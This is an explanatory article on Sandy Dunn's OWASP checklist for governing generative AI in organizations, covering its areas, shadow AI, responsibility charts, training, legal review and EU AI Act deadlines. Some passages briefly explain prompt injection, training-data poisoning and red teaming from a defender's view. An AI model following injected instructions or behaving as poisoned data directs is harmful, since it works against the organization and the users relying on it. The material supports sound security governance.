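# Sandy Dunn's governance and compliance advice for organizations deploying generative AI

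## What is Sandy Dunn's checklist, and what is it for?

The LLM AI Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist is a free guide for organizations that use, or plan to use, large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. Its lead author is Sandy Dunn, a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organization's information security. The publisher is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer-based non-profit that issues free security guidance. Although the title mentions cybersecurity, much of the document is about who answers for an AI system, what its licence allows, what staff need to learn and which laws apply. The guide is meant for executive, privacy, compliance and legal leaders as well as security teams, according to its download page, OWASP's *LLM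 Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024).

### Dunn, OWASP and the origin of the checklist

Dunn came to security through the computer industry. In a January 2024 podcast, ITSPmagazine's *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*, she recalled that Hewlett Packard hired her around 2001 to study competitors' multifunction printers, and that she began to wonder whether the company should worry about the security of the devices it shipped. She later became CISO at Blue Cross of Idaho, a health insurer. In February 2022 she left to become chief information officer and chief security officer at the start-up BreachQuest, according to Martin (2022), in *Cybersecurity Vet Sandy Dunn Joins BreachQuest as CIO and CSO*. She then held several CISO posts at young companies, including SPLX, which sells automated security testing of AI systems. SC Media's profile, *Sandy Dunn*,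 also lists her as an adjunct professor at Boise State University. By mid-2026 she had returned to healthcare as CISO of Knowtion Health, the post she held when she was interviewed for Alice's *AI in Healthcare*.

Dunn volunteers for OWASP, which is known for its "Top 10" lists of common security weaknesses in software. Steve Wilson started the Top 10 for LLM applications in spring 2023. By his account in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he collected the scattered research, had ChatGPT draft a list in the OWASP format and sent the result to one of OWASP's founders. The team published the list that summer. The effort has since grown into the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which had more than 30,000 members when OWASP (2026) announced the newest edition of the Top 10 in September.

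Dunn joined the early calls and mostly listened. The other volunteers were listing what could go wrong with LLMs, and she kept asking what a CISO should do about it. She suggested a checklist to Wilson, who told her to start a sub-project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*, work began in August 2023 because Dunn had noticed that other CISOs were confused about where to begin.

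The checklist was Dunn's attempt at a middle course between two extremes she described to ITSPmagazine. Some organizations were going "all in" on generative AI, and she wanted to stop them from connecting a poorly understood technology to their email and financial accounts. Others had decided to block it. She thought their blocks were probably failing because so many plug-ins and rival chatbots were available, and that a successful block would leave defenders with worse tools than their attackers.

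The checklist is voluntary. Dunn stressed in the same conversation that OWASP is "not a standards body" and does not try to make anyone do anything. Version 1.1 lists 15 contributors, including Dunn and Wilson, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt it.

### Versions

Dunn wrote the initial draft, which the revision history dates to November 1, 2023. By her own account, she rewrote it about five times as the technology changed. The team released a public draft, version 0.5, on December 6 as *LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist* (2023), which covered eight areas. Version 1.0, *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (2024), followed on February 19, 2024 and covered 13.

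The five new areas were threat modeling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system); testing, evaluation, verification and validation; model cards and risk cards; retrieval-augmented generation; and AI red teaming. The draft already had threat-modeling tasks under "adversarial risk", and its inventory section included a question about whether deployed AI systems needed red teaming. The team gave these subjects their own headings and added more on how to examine a model. It had earlier trimmed the legal material in Dunn's first draft because it relied too heavily on US rules.

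Version 1.1 came out in spring 2024, on May 7 according to OWASP's page. It kept the same 13 areas, with small edits that included image credits and a fuller definition of generative AI.

In early 2025, on ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Dunn said she was planning an update to the checklist. None had appeared by late November 2026, when OWASP was still offering version 1.1 alongside guides published that month. The page for OWASP's *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* listed version 1.1 in English and Japanese and version 1.0 in French. Dunn had meanwhile gone on to lead COMPASS, an OWASP tool for ranking AI threats. As a result of the delay, the checklist still reprints the Top 10 as it stood in early 2024, although OWASP has since issued new editions for 2025 and 2026.

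### What the 13 areas cover

Each area has a set of boxes to tick, and some areas also have a short introduction. Version 1.1 has 79 boxes. The checklist does not label its areas as technical or non-technical, so the last column below is a judgment based on each area's tasks.

| Area | Boxes | What it asks for | Governance or compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk | 3 | Watch competitors and attackers; update incident plans | No |
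| Threat modeling | 7 | Anticipate attacks that use AI or target it | No |
| AI asset inventory | 6 | List AI tools, their owners and their data | Yes |
| AI security and privacy training | 5 | Teach staff about ethics, law and new threats | Yes |
| Establish business cases | 6 | Weigh the value of each proposed use | Yes |
| Governance | 6 | Assign responsibility; write policies | Yes |
| Legal | 14 | Review contracts, liability and ownership | Yes |
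| Regulatory | 10 | Find the laws that apply; question vendors | Yes |
| Using or implementing LLM solutions | 14 | Secure the system and its suppliers | Partly |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | 2 | Test throughout a model's life; report to executives | Partly |
| Model cards and risk cards | 3 | Review and keep documents on each model | Yes |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 2 | Learn how to supply a model with relevant documents | No |
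| AI red teaming | 1 | Make simulated attacks a standard practice | Partly |

On this count, the seven areas marked "yes" contain 50 of the 79 boxes, and the legal and regulatory areas alone contain 24. But the number of boxes in an area is a poor guide to the effort it requires. The single box on red teaming could take a specialist team months, while the six under business cases are only examples of possible uses and the two under retrieval-augmented generation are links to further reading.

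### Five ways to deploy a model

Before working through the checklist's boxes, an organization is meant to decide how it will obtain and run its models. The checklist sets out five deployment types, ranging from staff using public consumer applications to the organization training a proprietary model on its own private data. Resilient Cyber's newsletter walk-through, *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, describes the range as running from public API access, in which a company's software sends requests to a provider's model, through licensed models to custom ones. An organization can also fine-tune a model, which means adapting one that somebody else has trained by using its own data.

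According to the checklist, the choice should depend on how sensitive the use is, what capabilities it needs and what resources the organization has. The checklist describes the decision as a balance of "convenience vs. control". More control also means more work and a different kind of work.

A company whose staff paste text into a public chatbot has no say over the model, its training data or the provider's security. It can decide what staff may enter and which terms of use to accept, so the tasks that matter are reviewing the licence and banning confidential data from tools the business does not manage. A company that licenses a model can demand more from its supplier, such as outside audits, penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) and commitments on availability. A company that trains its own model has no supplier to question about it, so it has to write the model's documentation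 itself. It also has to govern the training data and protect it from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data to change how the model behaves.

Readers have to work out for themselves which items apply to their type of deployment, because the checklist doesn't label them. A small firm that uses only public tools will find tasks that are irrelevant to it, such as controls on training pipelines.

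### Why a checklist, and why use AI at all

The team writes that checklists improve accuracy, clarify objectives, keep work consistent and reduce oversights, but cites no evidence for this. Rock Lambros, a security consultant and fellow OWASP volunteer, made a more modest case when he appeared with Dunn on ITSPmagazine in 2025. He said that AI is new to everybody, that people "don't know what they don't know", and that it is easier to start from something already on the whiteboard than from a blank one. His argument fits the checklist well, because many of its items are instructions to "review", "determine" or "establish" something, with no threshold for having done enough. That makes them more useful for opening a discussion between departments than for certifying its result.

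The team also warns that the list is "not exhaustive" and does not cover every use case or obligation. Organizations should extend it to suit their own uses and jurisdictions. It is not legal advice, and completing all 79 items does not show that a company complies with the law. Dunn told Alice in 2026 that security audits, like a health inspector's visit to a restaurant, are worth having but check only a minimum standard at one point in time.

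Between the draft and version 1.0, the team added a warning that organizations also face a threat from *not* using LLMs. They may fall behind competitors, look outdated to customers, stop innovating, make more human errors and waste staff time on work a machine could do. Security documents don't usually count abstention as a risk, but doing so follows from the definition the checklist adopts from the standard ISO 31000, under which risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". If a company's objectives include growth, a missed opportunity counts as a risk under this definition, as a data breach does.

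The team asserts these costs only in general terms, and whether they are real depends on how well an LLM does the particular job. Dunn told ITSPmagazine that people were trying to use LLMs for everything and that another method might suit the problem better, which is why she wants a business case first. Her own argument against abstaining is more about security. Attackers already use these tools to work faster, so a defender who refuses them is at a disadvantage even if sales don't suffer.

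### A new mindset or long-established practices?

When version 1.0 appeared, Dunn gave Infosecurity Magazine four messages that she wanted readers to take from it:

- Generative AI differs vastly from the technologies that security teams have protected before, and it requires "a completely different mindset".
- It favours attackers, because there is so much to attack and the systems are so complex. The first thing to address is how quickly attackers can speed up their work with it.
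- Organizations should approach AI holistically.
- They should let existing legislation inform their strategy, since privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already affect how a business may use AI, even though few laws specific to AI were enforceable at the time.

The opening message is in some tension with the checklist's statement that long-established practices remain "the best way" to find and fix problems, and in slight tension with her own advice to start from existing law.

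Dunn explained the new mindset on ITSPmagazine in 2025. LLMs are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. In ordinary software testing "a pass was a pass", but an attack on an LLM that fails once may succeed on the fifth attempt, and one that never worked may start to work after somebody adjusts the model. Organizations therefore have to accept more uncertainty about whether a system is secure. In 2026 she told Alice that "what we're scared of hasn't changed that much", and that the difference was the speed of an incident and its "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads.

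The two claims are mostly compatible if they apply to different things. Listing systems, naming owners, limiting access and questioning suppliers work much as they did before, because they act on the organization around the model. But how much a successful test proves has changed. The team seems to have moved towards this view as it revised the text. The December 2023 draft told readers simply to apply existing privacy, governance and security practices, while Version 1.0 also tells them to add AI-specific ones "when required".

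One sentence in the checklist is hard to reconcile with Dunn's interviews. After naming prompt injection among the weaknesses of LLMs, the checklist states that "existing best practices are the best way to solve these issues". Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the material a model processes, so that the model follows them. With a conventional database, programmers can keep a user's input separate from the program's commands, but the checklist itself states a few pages earlier that LLMs allow no such strict separation. Dunn told ITSPmagazine that no complete fix exists, and in 2026 she called prompt injection "unsolvable" until engineers redesign the systems. Established practices can still limit the damage from an attack, for instance by giving the model access to as little as possible, but they don't remove the flaw, so Dunn's interviews are a better guide on this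 point than the checklist.

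## What should an organization settle before its staff use AI?

"I actually start with business case," Dunn told ITSPmagazine in January 2024, whereas the checklist opens with attackers and doesn't reach business cases until its fifth area. After that, an organization should decide on a policy, find out where it already has AI, put somebody in charge and tell staff where to take their questions. In practice, it should look for existing AI before it writes the policy, because otherwise the rules will probably miss tools that people already use. Training comes last, since there is little to teach until the rules exist.

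### The business case

Dunn advises organizations to define the problem before choosing an LLM to solve it, since their current method may turn out to be the cheapest. She compared putting an LLM into an unprepared organization to throwing a stick of dynamite into a dysfunctional bike factory and hoping it becomes more efficient. A company that doesn't know where its data is, or that has neglected basic security, should fix that before it adds anything new.

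The checklist gives less help than Dunn does. Its introduction to this area says a solid business case balances risk against benefit and tests the return on investment. But its six boxes name only broad uses, such as market research or document translation, and almost any project would fit "better operational efficiency". The checklist has no method for estimating a return, putting a cost on a risk or comparing an LLM with a simpler alternative.

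A rough version of that comparison is easy to make. Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to answer employees' questions about leave, expenses and claims procedures. Its help desk receives 2,000 such questions a month and spends ten minutes on each, 333 hours in all. The insurer expects the assistant to handle 60% of them, which would save 200 hours. Keeping the assistant's documents up to date would take 40 hours. If 2% of its 1,200 answers are wrong and each takes an hour to correct, that would take another 24 hours, leaving a saving of 136 hours a month.

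A better search page might handle 40% of the questions and need 20 hours of upkeep, saving 113 hours a month. The assistant would save 23 hours more, before counting the licence fee. If each mistake takes two hours to fix, that advantage disappears. The choice therefore depends on the error rate and the time needed to fix each error, both of which the insurer could measure in a small pilot.

Chris Hughes, president of the digital services company Aquia, reviewed the checklist in his newsletter Resilient Cyber. He wrote that most organizations don't establish a coherent business case for new technology, and that the same happened with cloud computing. He gave no figures, so this is a consultant's impression, but it supports Dunn's decision to put the step first.

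### The inventory, and why it is hard to complete

The inventory should cover AI that the organization builds and AI that it buys. The checklist has six items here, and four of them describe what to record and how to keep the record current:

- Services, tools and owners. The organization lists each AI product it uses and gives it a tag in the system that tracks its other equipment and software. The owner is the person who answers for how staff use it.
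- AI components in the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a list of the components and dependencies that make up a piece of software. If somebody finds a flaw in a model or a code library, the SBOM shows which applications contain it. Resilient Cyber notes that CycloneDX, OWASP's format for these lists, also supports machine-learning components.
- Data sources and their sensitivity. Each source gets a label: protected, confidential or public. The access rules discussed below depend on these labels.
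- An onboarding process. A new tool needs a known route into the organization, with somebody to request it, somebody to check it and somebody to approve it. Hughes adds a process for removing tools, which the checklist leaves out.

The remaining two items are to determine whether deployed systems need simulated attacks and to make sure skilled administrators are available, in-house or from outside. The entry for the insurer's assistant would list the supplier and model version, an owner in human resources (HR), and the folders of documents the assistant reads, with a label for each.

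That entry is easy to write because the insurer chose the assistant. It is harder to write entries for shadow AI, meaning AI tools or features that an organization uses without having approved them. The checklist calls shadow AI the most pressing threat for many organizations apart from deliberate attackers. Some of it comes from employees who open a chatbot or install a browser plug-in. Some comes from suppliers adding LLM features to existing products through updates, which requires no new action by anyone in the organization. Dunn's example on ITSPmagazine was that a company running Workday, a widely used HR system, already has AI. An inventory based on purchase records would list such a product but not the AI inside it, and would miss free tools.

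Estimates of how common shadow AI is vary widely. Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office professionals for PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for managing IT incidents, and found that 66% had used AI tools at work although they believed company policy did not permit it. The respondents worked outside IT at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. In a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026). That survey covered 6,000 full-time employees at organizations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (2026).

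The two surveys measured different things, since PagerDuty's figure includes anyone who broke a rule even once, and only Lenovo's can include people whose employers have no rule. Both companies sell to IT departments and relied on employees' self-reports, so neither percentage is a good estimate for a particular firm. Even the lower range would leave an inventory substantially incomplete.

Some line managers already know that their staff use shadow AI, so an organization compiling an inventory could ask them as well as search network logs. In an employee survey reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the Shadows*, three-quarters of those who used shadow AI admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools, yet 57% said their direct managers knew about the tools and supported their use. Employees may turn to shadow AI because approved tools are missing or inadequate.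 About half of employees (52%) said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

### Responsibilities and rules

Once an organization knows what it has, it can decide who answers for each part. The checklist recommends a RACI chart, a table that shows who does each task (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), who is consulted beforehand and who is informed afterwards. Usually only one party is accountable for a task, so that two departments don't each assume the other is handling it. The checklist calls for named owners so that somebody who knows the system can react quickly, before a fault damages other business processes.

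The insurer's chart might look like this, with R for responsible, A for accountable, C for consulted and I for informed:

| Task | HR | IT | CISO's team | Legal and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the business case | R, A | C | C | I |
| Choose and label the assistant's documents | R, A | C | C | C |
| Review the supplier's licence | I | I | C | R, A |
| Enforce access limits | I | R | A | I |

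The next item is an AI policy "supported by established policy", such as the organization's existing rules on conduct, data protection and software. The insurer already forbids its staff to send customer records to outsiders, so it can add a sentence saying that a public chatbot counts as an outsider. Staff will recognize the rule, and managers will know how to enforce it. A separate AI policy that repeated the data protection rules in new words would eventually contradict them.

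Employees also need an answer to the more practical question of which tool they may use for what. The checklist's answer is an acceptable use matrix, a table that matches tools with purposes and data. It provides no template, but three rows would cover most of the insurer's needs:

| Tool | Permitted uses | Permitted data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Questions about leave, expenses and claims procedures | Its approved documents; no customer details in questions |
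| Licensed writing assistant | Drafting letters, summarizing meetings | Internal and confidential data, but no medical records |
| Public chatbots | General research, help with wording | Public information only |

The checklist's most demanding rule in this area is that models should use only data "classified for the minimum access level of any user of the system". The user with the fewest permissions therefore sets the limit for everybody.

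Suppose the insurer opens its assistant to all employees, including temporary call-centre workers. Those workers may read the staff handbook and the claims manual, but not customers' medical files or the fraud investigation guide. Under the rule, the assistant can draw only on the handbook and the manual. A fraud investigator who asks about the fraud guide gets no answer, even though the investigator is allowed to read it.

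The rule is strict because a model can't reliably withhold information from one user while sharing it with another, so anything it has access to may end up in an answer to the wrong person. This matters most when an organization has trained a model on its own documents, because no one can then limit a particular user to only part of what the model has learned.

The insurer could avoid the problem by building a second assistant for investigators, all of whom may see the fraud guide. It could also use retrieval-augmented generation to fetch documents for each question, and check the user's permissions before the model sees them. The second option is more convenient and now common, but it is looser than the checklist's wording, because the system can reach every document and relies on the permission check alone to restrict access.

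Neither option helps if the permissions are wrong. If somebody saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that every employee can open, the rule allows the assistant to use it. Few people would find the file by browsing, but an assistant could find it when asked an ordinary question about pay. This is a practical reason for Dunn's advice to sort out data before adding an LLM.

The checklist's example of the rule is unhelpful. The rule covers what the organization's own model can read, while the example is an update to the data protection policy telling staff not to put protected or confidential data into tools the business doesn't manage. That update is sensible, but an organization that made only that change would still have to decide what its own model can read.

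The same item calls for "technical enforcement". Gu, CISO for China at the consumer health company Haleon, agrees. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu argues that a ban on uploading sensitive data is necessary but not enough, because the organization also has to be able to detect risky use, control the approved tools and respond when something goes wrong. Gu suggests setting technical conditions that each use must meet before it goes live, such as those on access, logging and how long the supplier keeps data. The acceptable use matrix would then describe limits the software imposes, at least for the tools the organization controls.

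Many organizations don't have a finished AI policy. The Ponemon Institute conducts an annual study of data breaches, which IBM pays for, analyzes and publishes. The 2025 edition covered 600 organizations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one (IBM, 2025). Only 34% of those with a policy regularly checked for unapproved AI.

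The 2026 edition studied 602 breached organizations, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The share without a finished policy had risen to 68%, with 35% having none and 33% still developing one. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that split and adds that the study drew on 3,558 interviews and that IBM sells the kind of security products the findings favour. Only 38% of organizations required IT's approval before anybody deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026) reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% of the sample to 43%.

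These numbers show that many organizations still haven't done the checklist's governance tasks two years after its publication. The headline figures can't establish whether those tasks prevent breaches, because every organization in the sample had suffered one. The rise in shadow AI incidents could reflect better detection as well as more use.

### Hughes's two objections

Hughes told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that he saw two difficulties in putting the checklist into practice. One is deciding which tasks to do first. Organizations differ in industry, regulation, appetite for risk and the sensitivity of their data, so they will rank them differently. The other is getting colleagues to take part. Legal and compliance staff have to give the work time and attention, and they may need to learn about the technology before they can judge it.

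A RACI chart doesn't help with the first problem, because it assigns someone to review the insurer's licence but doesn't show whether to do that before or after labelling documents. The business case helps a little, since an organization can start with the tasks its chosen use requires and leave the rest. Dunn seems to have recognized the gap. In 2025 she told ITSPmagazine about a tool, the forerunner of COMPASS, that she had built to help organizations set priorities.

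The chart helps somewhat with the second problem. Lawyers told to "get involved in AI" may reasonably fear an open-ended commitment. In the insurer's chart, they carry out one task, advise on another and need only an update on two more. An organization can also use the chart to spot a missing department before the project starts. In the same ReversingLabs article, Shing-hon Lau, an AI security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested starting by finding an expert for each of the checklist's main subjects.

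Assigning someone a letter in a responsibility chart doesn't give them the time or knowledge to do the job. If the CISO fills in the legal department's column without asking, the chart lists work that legal hasn't agreed to do. Someone senior to both departments has to approve the chart and free up the hours, but the checklist doesn't include that step. The problem is common. Security Management reports that in IBM's 2026 study, only 19% of organizations said their governance and security teams coordinated their work.

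### Training

The checklist recommends teaching everyone which uses of AI the organization permits, the ethical and legal issues (including warranties, licences and copyright), and the new threats. These include cloned voices, cloned images and more spear phishing, which is fraudulent email written for a particular person. It recommends further training for HR, legal, developers, data teams and security teams. The people who build and protect a deployed system should learn how to secure the deployment process, but the checklist gives little detail on what the other specialists should learn. At the insurer, HR would need to know how to check and correct the assistant's documents, and the lawyers would need to know what the supplier may do with employees' questions.

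In the Lenovo survey, 31% of employees who used AI received no training from their employer, according to Help Net Security. Training is also a legal matter in the EU, where the AI Act addresses staff's "AI literacy".

There is unusually good evidence on whether the security part of such training works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, the hospital sent its staff ten kinds of simulated phishing emails. Employees in four groups who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in a control group saw an ordinary error message.

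The training made little difference. Averaged across the emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

One reason is that people didn't read the material. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and they completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who were assigned one and didn't finish. The difference may be partly because careful people are more likely to finish, though Ho and colleagues point out that employees who finished a static page showed no such benefit.

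They also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked. This result is weaker than the other because the hospital did not assign the timing of the course at random.

The trial is most relevant to the checklist's advice to update security awareness training. Adding a module on voice cloning to an annual course will probably achieve little by itself. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would rather organizations spend money on two-factor authentication and on password managers that work only on the correct website. The equivalent for cloned voices is a fixed procedure, such as calling back on a known number before changing a customer's bank details. This procedure protects the insurer even when an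 employee is fooled.

The trial took place at one healthcare organization and measured resistance to deception, which is harder to teach than a rule. It doesn't show whether people can learn which tools they may use or who owns the text a chatbot produces. Employees can also look up a three-row matrix when they need it, so they have to remember much less than they would from an annual course.

The training area of the December 2023 draft had only three items, all about instruction. The team later added two about communication. One is to engage with employees and address their concerns about planned LLM projects. The other is to communicate openly about how the organization uses AI, including in managing its own staff, and how it governs that use.

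Both boxes are mainly about what the employer should explain and listen to. In Resilient Cyber, Hughes described a further benefit: staff will say which AI tools they use if there is trust, but will keep using them without saying so if they fear punishment. None of the surveys tests this, but it is plausible, and it connects training with the gaps in the inventory. The insurer could ask every team what it uses, promise not to discipline anyone for the answers, and look for approved replacements for any unapproved tools that are useful.

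## What legal and regulatory review does the checklist ask for?

The legal section of Dunn's checklist opens with a warning that many legal implications of AI are "undefined and potentially very costly", and it calls for IT, security and legal staff to look for the gaps together. Most of its 14 items are documents for them to reread. Most of the ten regulatory items concern hiring and employee monitoring. Neither list explains what the law requires, and some of the legal background is now out of date.

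### Contracts and user agreements

Five of the checklist's legal items deal with agreements. A company that uses AI often has both a supplier and customers, and it probably wrote its contracts with them before generative AI was available.

The checklist recommends reading the end-user licence agreement of each AI platform. These agreements differ in how they treat users' prompts, who owns the output, what the customer may do with it and who is liable. The insurer from the earlier examples lets staff put confidential data into its licensed writing assistant. This is sensible only if the licence stops the supplier from reusing that data, so the insurer's lawyers need to read the licence before the insurer publishes its acceptable use matrix.

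On the customers' side, the checklist recommends changing the company's own terms so that it does not become liable for plagiarism, bias or infringement in AI-generated content. This protects the company less than the wording suggests. A disclaimer binds the customers who accept it, but not a novelist whose text the model has copied or a job applicant whom it has ranked unfairly. (Plagiarism is also not a legal wrong in itself in most places. Copyright infringement is.)

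The other agreements are product warranties, where someone has to take responsibility for the parts that involve AI, and contracts with outside workers. A freelance programmer who uses a chatbot may deliver code that the company can't own, or may paste the company's confidential files into a public tool. An older contract may not forbid either.

### Who owns what a model writes

Four checklist items concern intellectual property. They combine the risk that the company can't stop others from copying its AI-generated work with the risk that the work copies someone else's. The checklist's remedy for both is to restrict or prohibit generative AI wherever enforceable rights matter.

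The first worry is based on the checklist's statement that copyright requires human authorship, which is still true in the United States. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose only listed author was a machine.

Few companies are in Thaler's position, because their staff usually edit what a model produces. A January 2025 Copyright Office report concluded that people can own what they contribute by selecting, arranging or changing the output, but that writing a prompt is generally not enough. A company can therefore own the changes its programmers make to generated code, but a module pasted in unchanged may have no protection. Version-control software already records who changed what, which would be useful evidence in a dispute.

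A ban seems excessive for most internal software. Outsiders never see it, and trade secret law can protect it whether a person or an AI wrote it. A ban makes more sense for a product whose value lies in the code or text that the company sells.

The second worry is harder to deal with in-house. A customer can't inspect everything a supplier used to train its model, so it can't rule out that an output reproduces a protected work. It can, however, negotiate over who pays if that happens.

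### Liability, indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of another. According to the checklist, indemnity clauses are meant to place responsibility on whoever was more at fault or had the best chance of preventing the event. In practice, a clause may be less fair than that, because its terms depend on what the parties negotiate. For example, a large supplier may offer to cover copyright claims but not losses caused by a wrong answer.

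The checklist also recommends "guardrails" for determining whether the provider or the user caused an event. It doesn't define them, but good records would be a large part of them. Suppose the insurer's staff assistant gives a call-centre worker the wrong deadline, and a customer loses a claim. The model may have misstated the deadline in the manual, HR may have loaded an old edition, or the worker may have asked about the wrong policy. Unless the insurer has kept a record of the question, the documents retrieved and the model version, it will struggle to prove that the provider was at fault.

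Another checklist item covers injury and property damage. This matters far more for an assistant that recommends doses of medicine than for one that answers questions about leave. The law is also getting stricter in the EU, where a 2024 product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Producers can be liable for a defect even if nobody proves they were careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

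The checklist warns that directors' and officers' policies and commercial general liability policies are "likely insufficient". It gives no evidence, but the reason is probably that a customer's financial loss from a chatbot's mistake may fall under neither. Directors' and officers' policies cover claims against managers over their decisions, and general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. A useful step is to describe a few specific accidents to the broker, such as the missed deadline, and ask in writing which policy would pay.

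The two remaining legal items are to make sure that AI systems don't collect or share sensitive information without consent or authorization, and to assess whether tools for hiring or managing employees could lead to claims of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating a group differently, while disparate impact means using a neutral-looking method that disadvantages a group without good reason. Hiring software is more likely to cause disparate impact, since a model can learn a pattern that nobody intended.

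### Regulatory boxes about employees

The regulatory area begins with a broad instruction to find out which national, state and other rules apply, then covers employment. One item covers electronic monitoring of employees and automated employment decisions in Vermont, California, Maryland, New York and New Jersey. Another covers consent to facial recognition and video analysis in Illinois, Maryland, Washington and Vermont. Most of the remaining items are questions for companies that sell hiring tools.

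The emphasis on hiring tools is odd because the checklist's stated main focus is large language models that generate content. Many hiring tools only score or sort applicants, and employers used them long before ChatGPT. But the emphasis is good advice for a company that has just made an inventory, because an old screening tool may carry more legal risk than a new chatbot.

The last box covers laws specific to the organization, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a US law that requires those who run retirement plans to act in the members' interest. According to the checklist, a chatbot might not meet this duty. The insurer's assistant could answer questions about leave without falling under this law, but the law could apply once HR adds the pension handbook.

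### Why the legal material is so general

Dunn's first draft covered much more law, including US state privacy rules. She started adding the laws of India, China and Spain because OWASP is a worldwide organization, she told ITSPmagazine while the public draft was open for comment. She then realized that the subject was bigger than LLMs and belonged with a separate OWASP group on AI security and privacy, led by Rob van der Veer. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Dunn decided the material was a better fit for the OWASP AI Exchange, which gathers contributions for that group's guide.

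The cut was reasonable, since a volunteer team could hardly keep a worldwide survey of AI law up to date. But it didn't fully solve the problem. The remaining checklist items name seven US states and a US pension law, while none is for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). European law appears only in the introduction above them.

That omission is unfortunate because Dunn herself advises starting from existing law, with the GDPR as her example. She told ITSPmagazine that, as she recalled, ten US states had passed privacy laws in 2023. Some dealt with biometrics and some mentioned AI, but even a law that didn't mention AI could affect an AI project. The checklist makes a similar point about the GDPR, whose rules on data collection, security, fairness, accuracy and accountability apply regardless of the technology.

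The GDPR, an older law, already limits automated decisions. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision when someone else relies on it heavily. Although the case concerned loans, an employer that interviews only the applicants a tool ranks highest should take the ruling seriously.

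Another advantage of starting from existing law became clear in 2026, when the dates in the EU's newer AI law changed but the GDPR stayed in force.

### What the EU AI Act now requires of deployers

The checklist correctly says that the EU AI Act would apply in 2025 at the earliest, but that is no longer enough to plan by. The Act has different rules for providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use one under their own authority. Most readers of the checklist are deployers, but a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

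The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Guides from before that date therefore give the wrong deadline for hiring tools. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

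| Deployer's duty | Start date | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses, such as inferring employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 | Added bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material, from December 2, 2026 |
| Support staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | Weakened the duty |
| Disclose deepfakes, some AI-written public information, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorization | August 2, 2026 | Left the date alone |
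| Meet the rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring | December 2, 2027 | Moved it from August 2, 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Moved it from August 2, 2027 |

The original Act required organizations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty burdened small companies in particular. A company can probably meet the new requirement with the training in the checklist, as long as it fits the training to what its staff know and how the system is used. But the duty now concerns effort, so a company might comply even if its course changes behaviour as little as the hospital's phishing lessons did.

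The transparency rules cover less than many people assume. The Commission issued guidelines on them in July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI. A deployer must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This rule does not require an insurer to label a letter to one customer that it drafted with AI.

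The deadline did change for one transparency duty, which requires providers to mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it. The law firm VdA describes this duty as postponed to December 2, 2026, but the extension applied only to systems already on the market before August 2. Providers of newer systems had to comply from the start.

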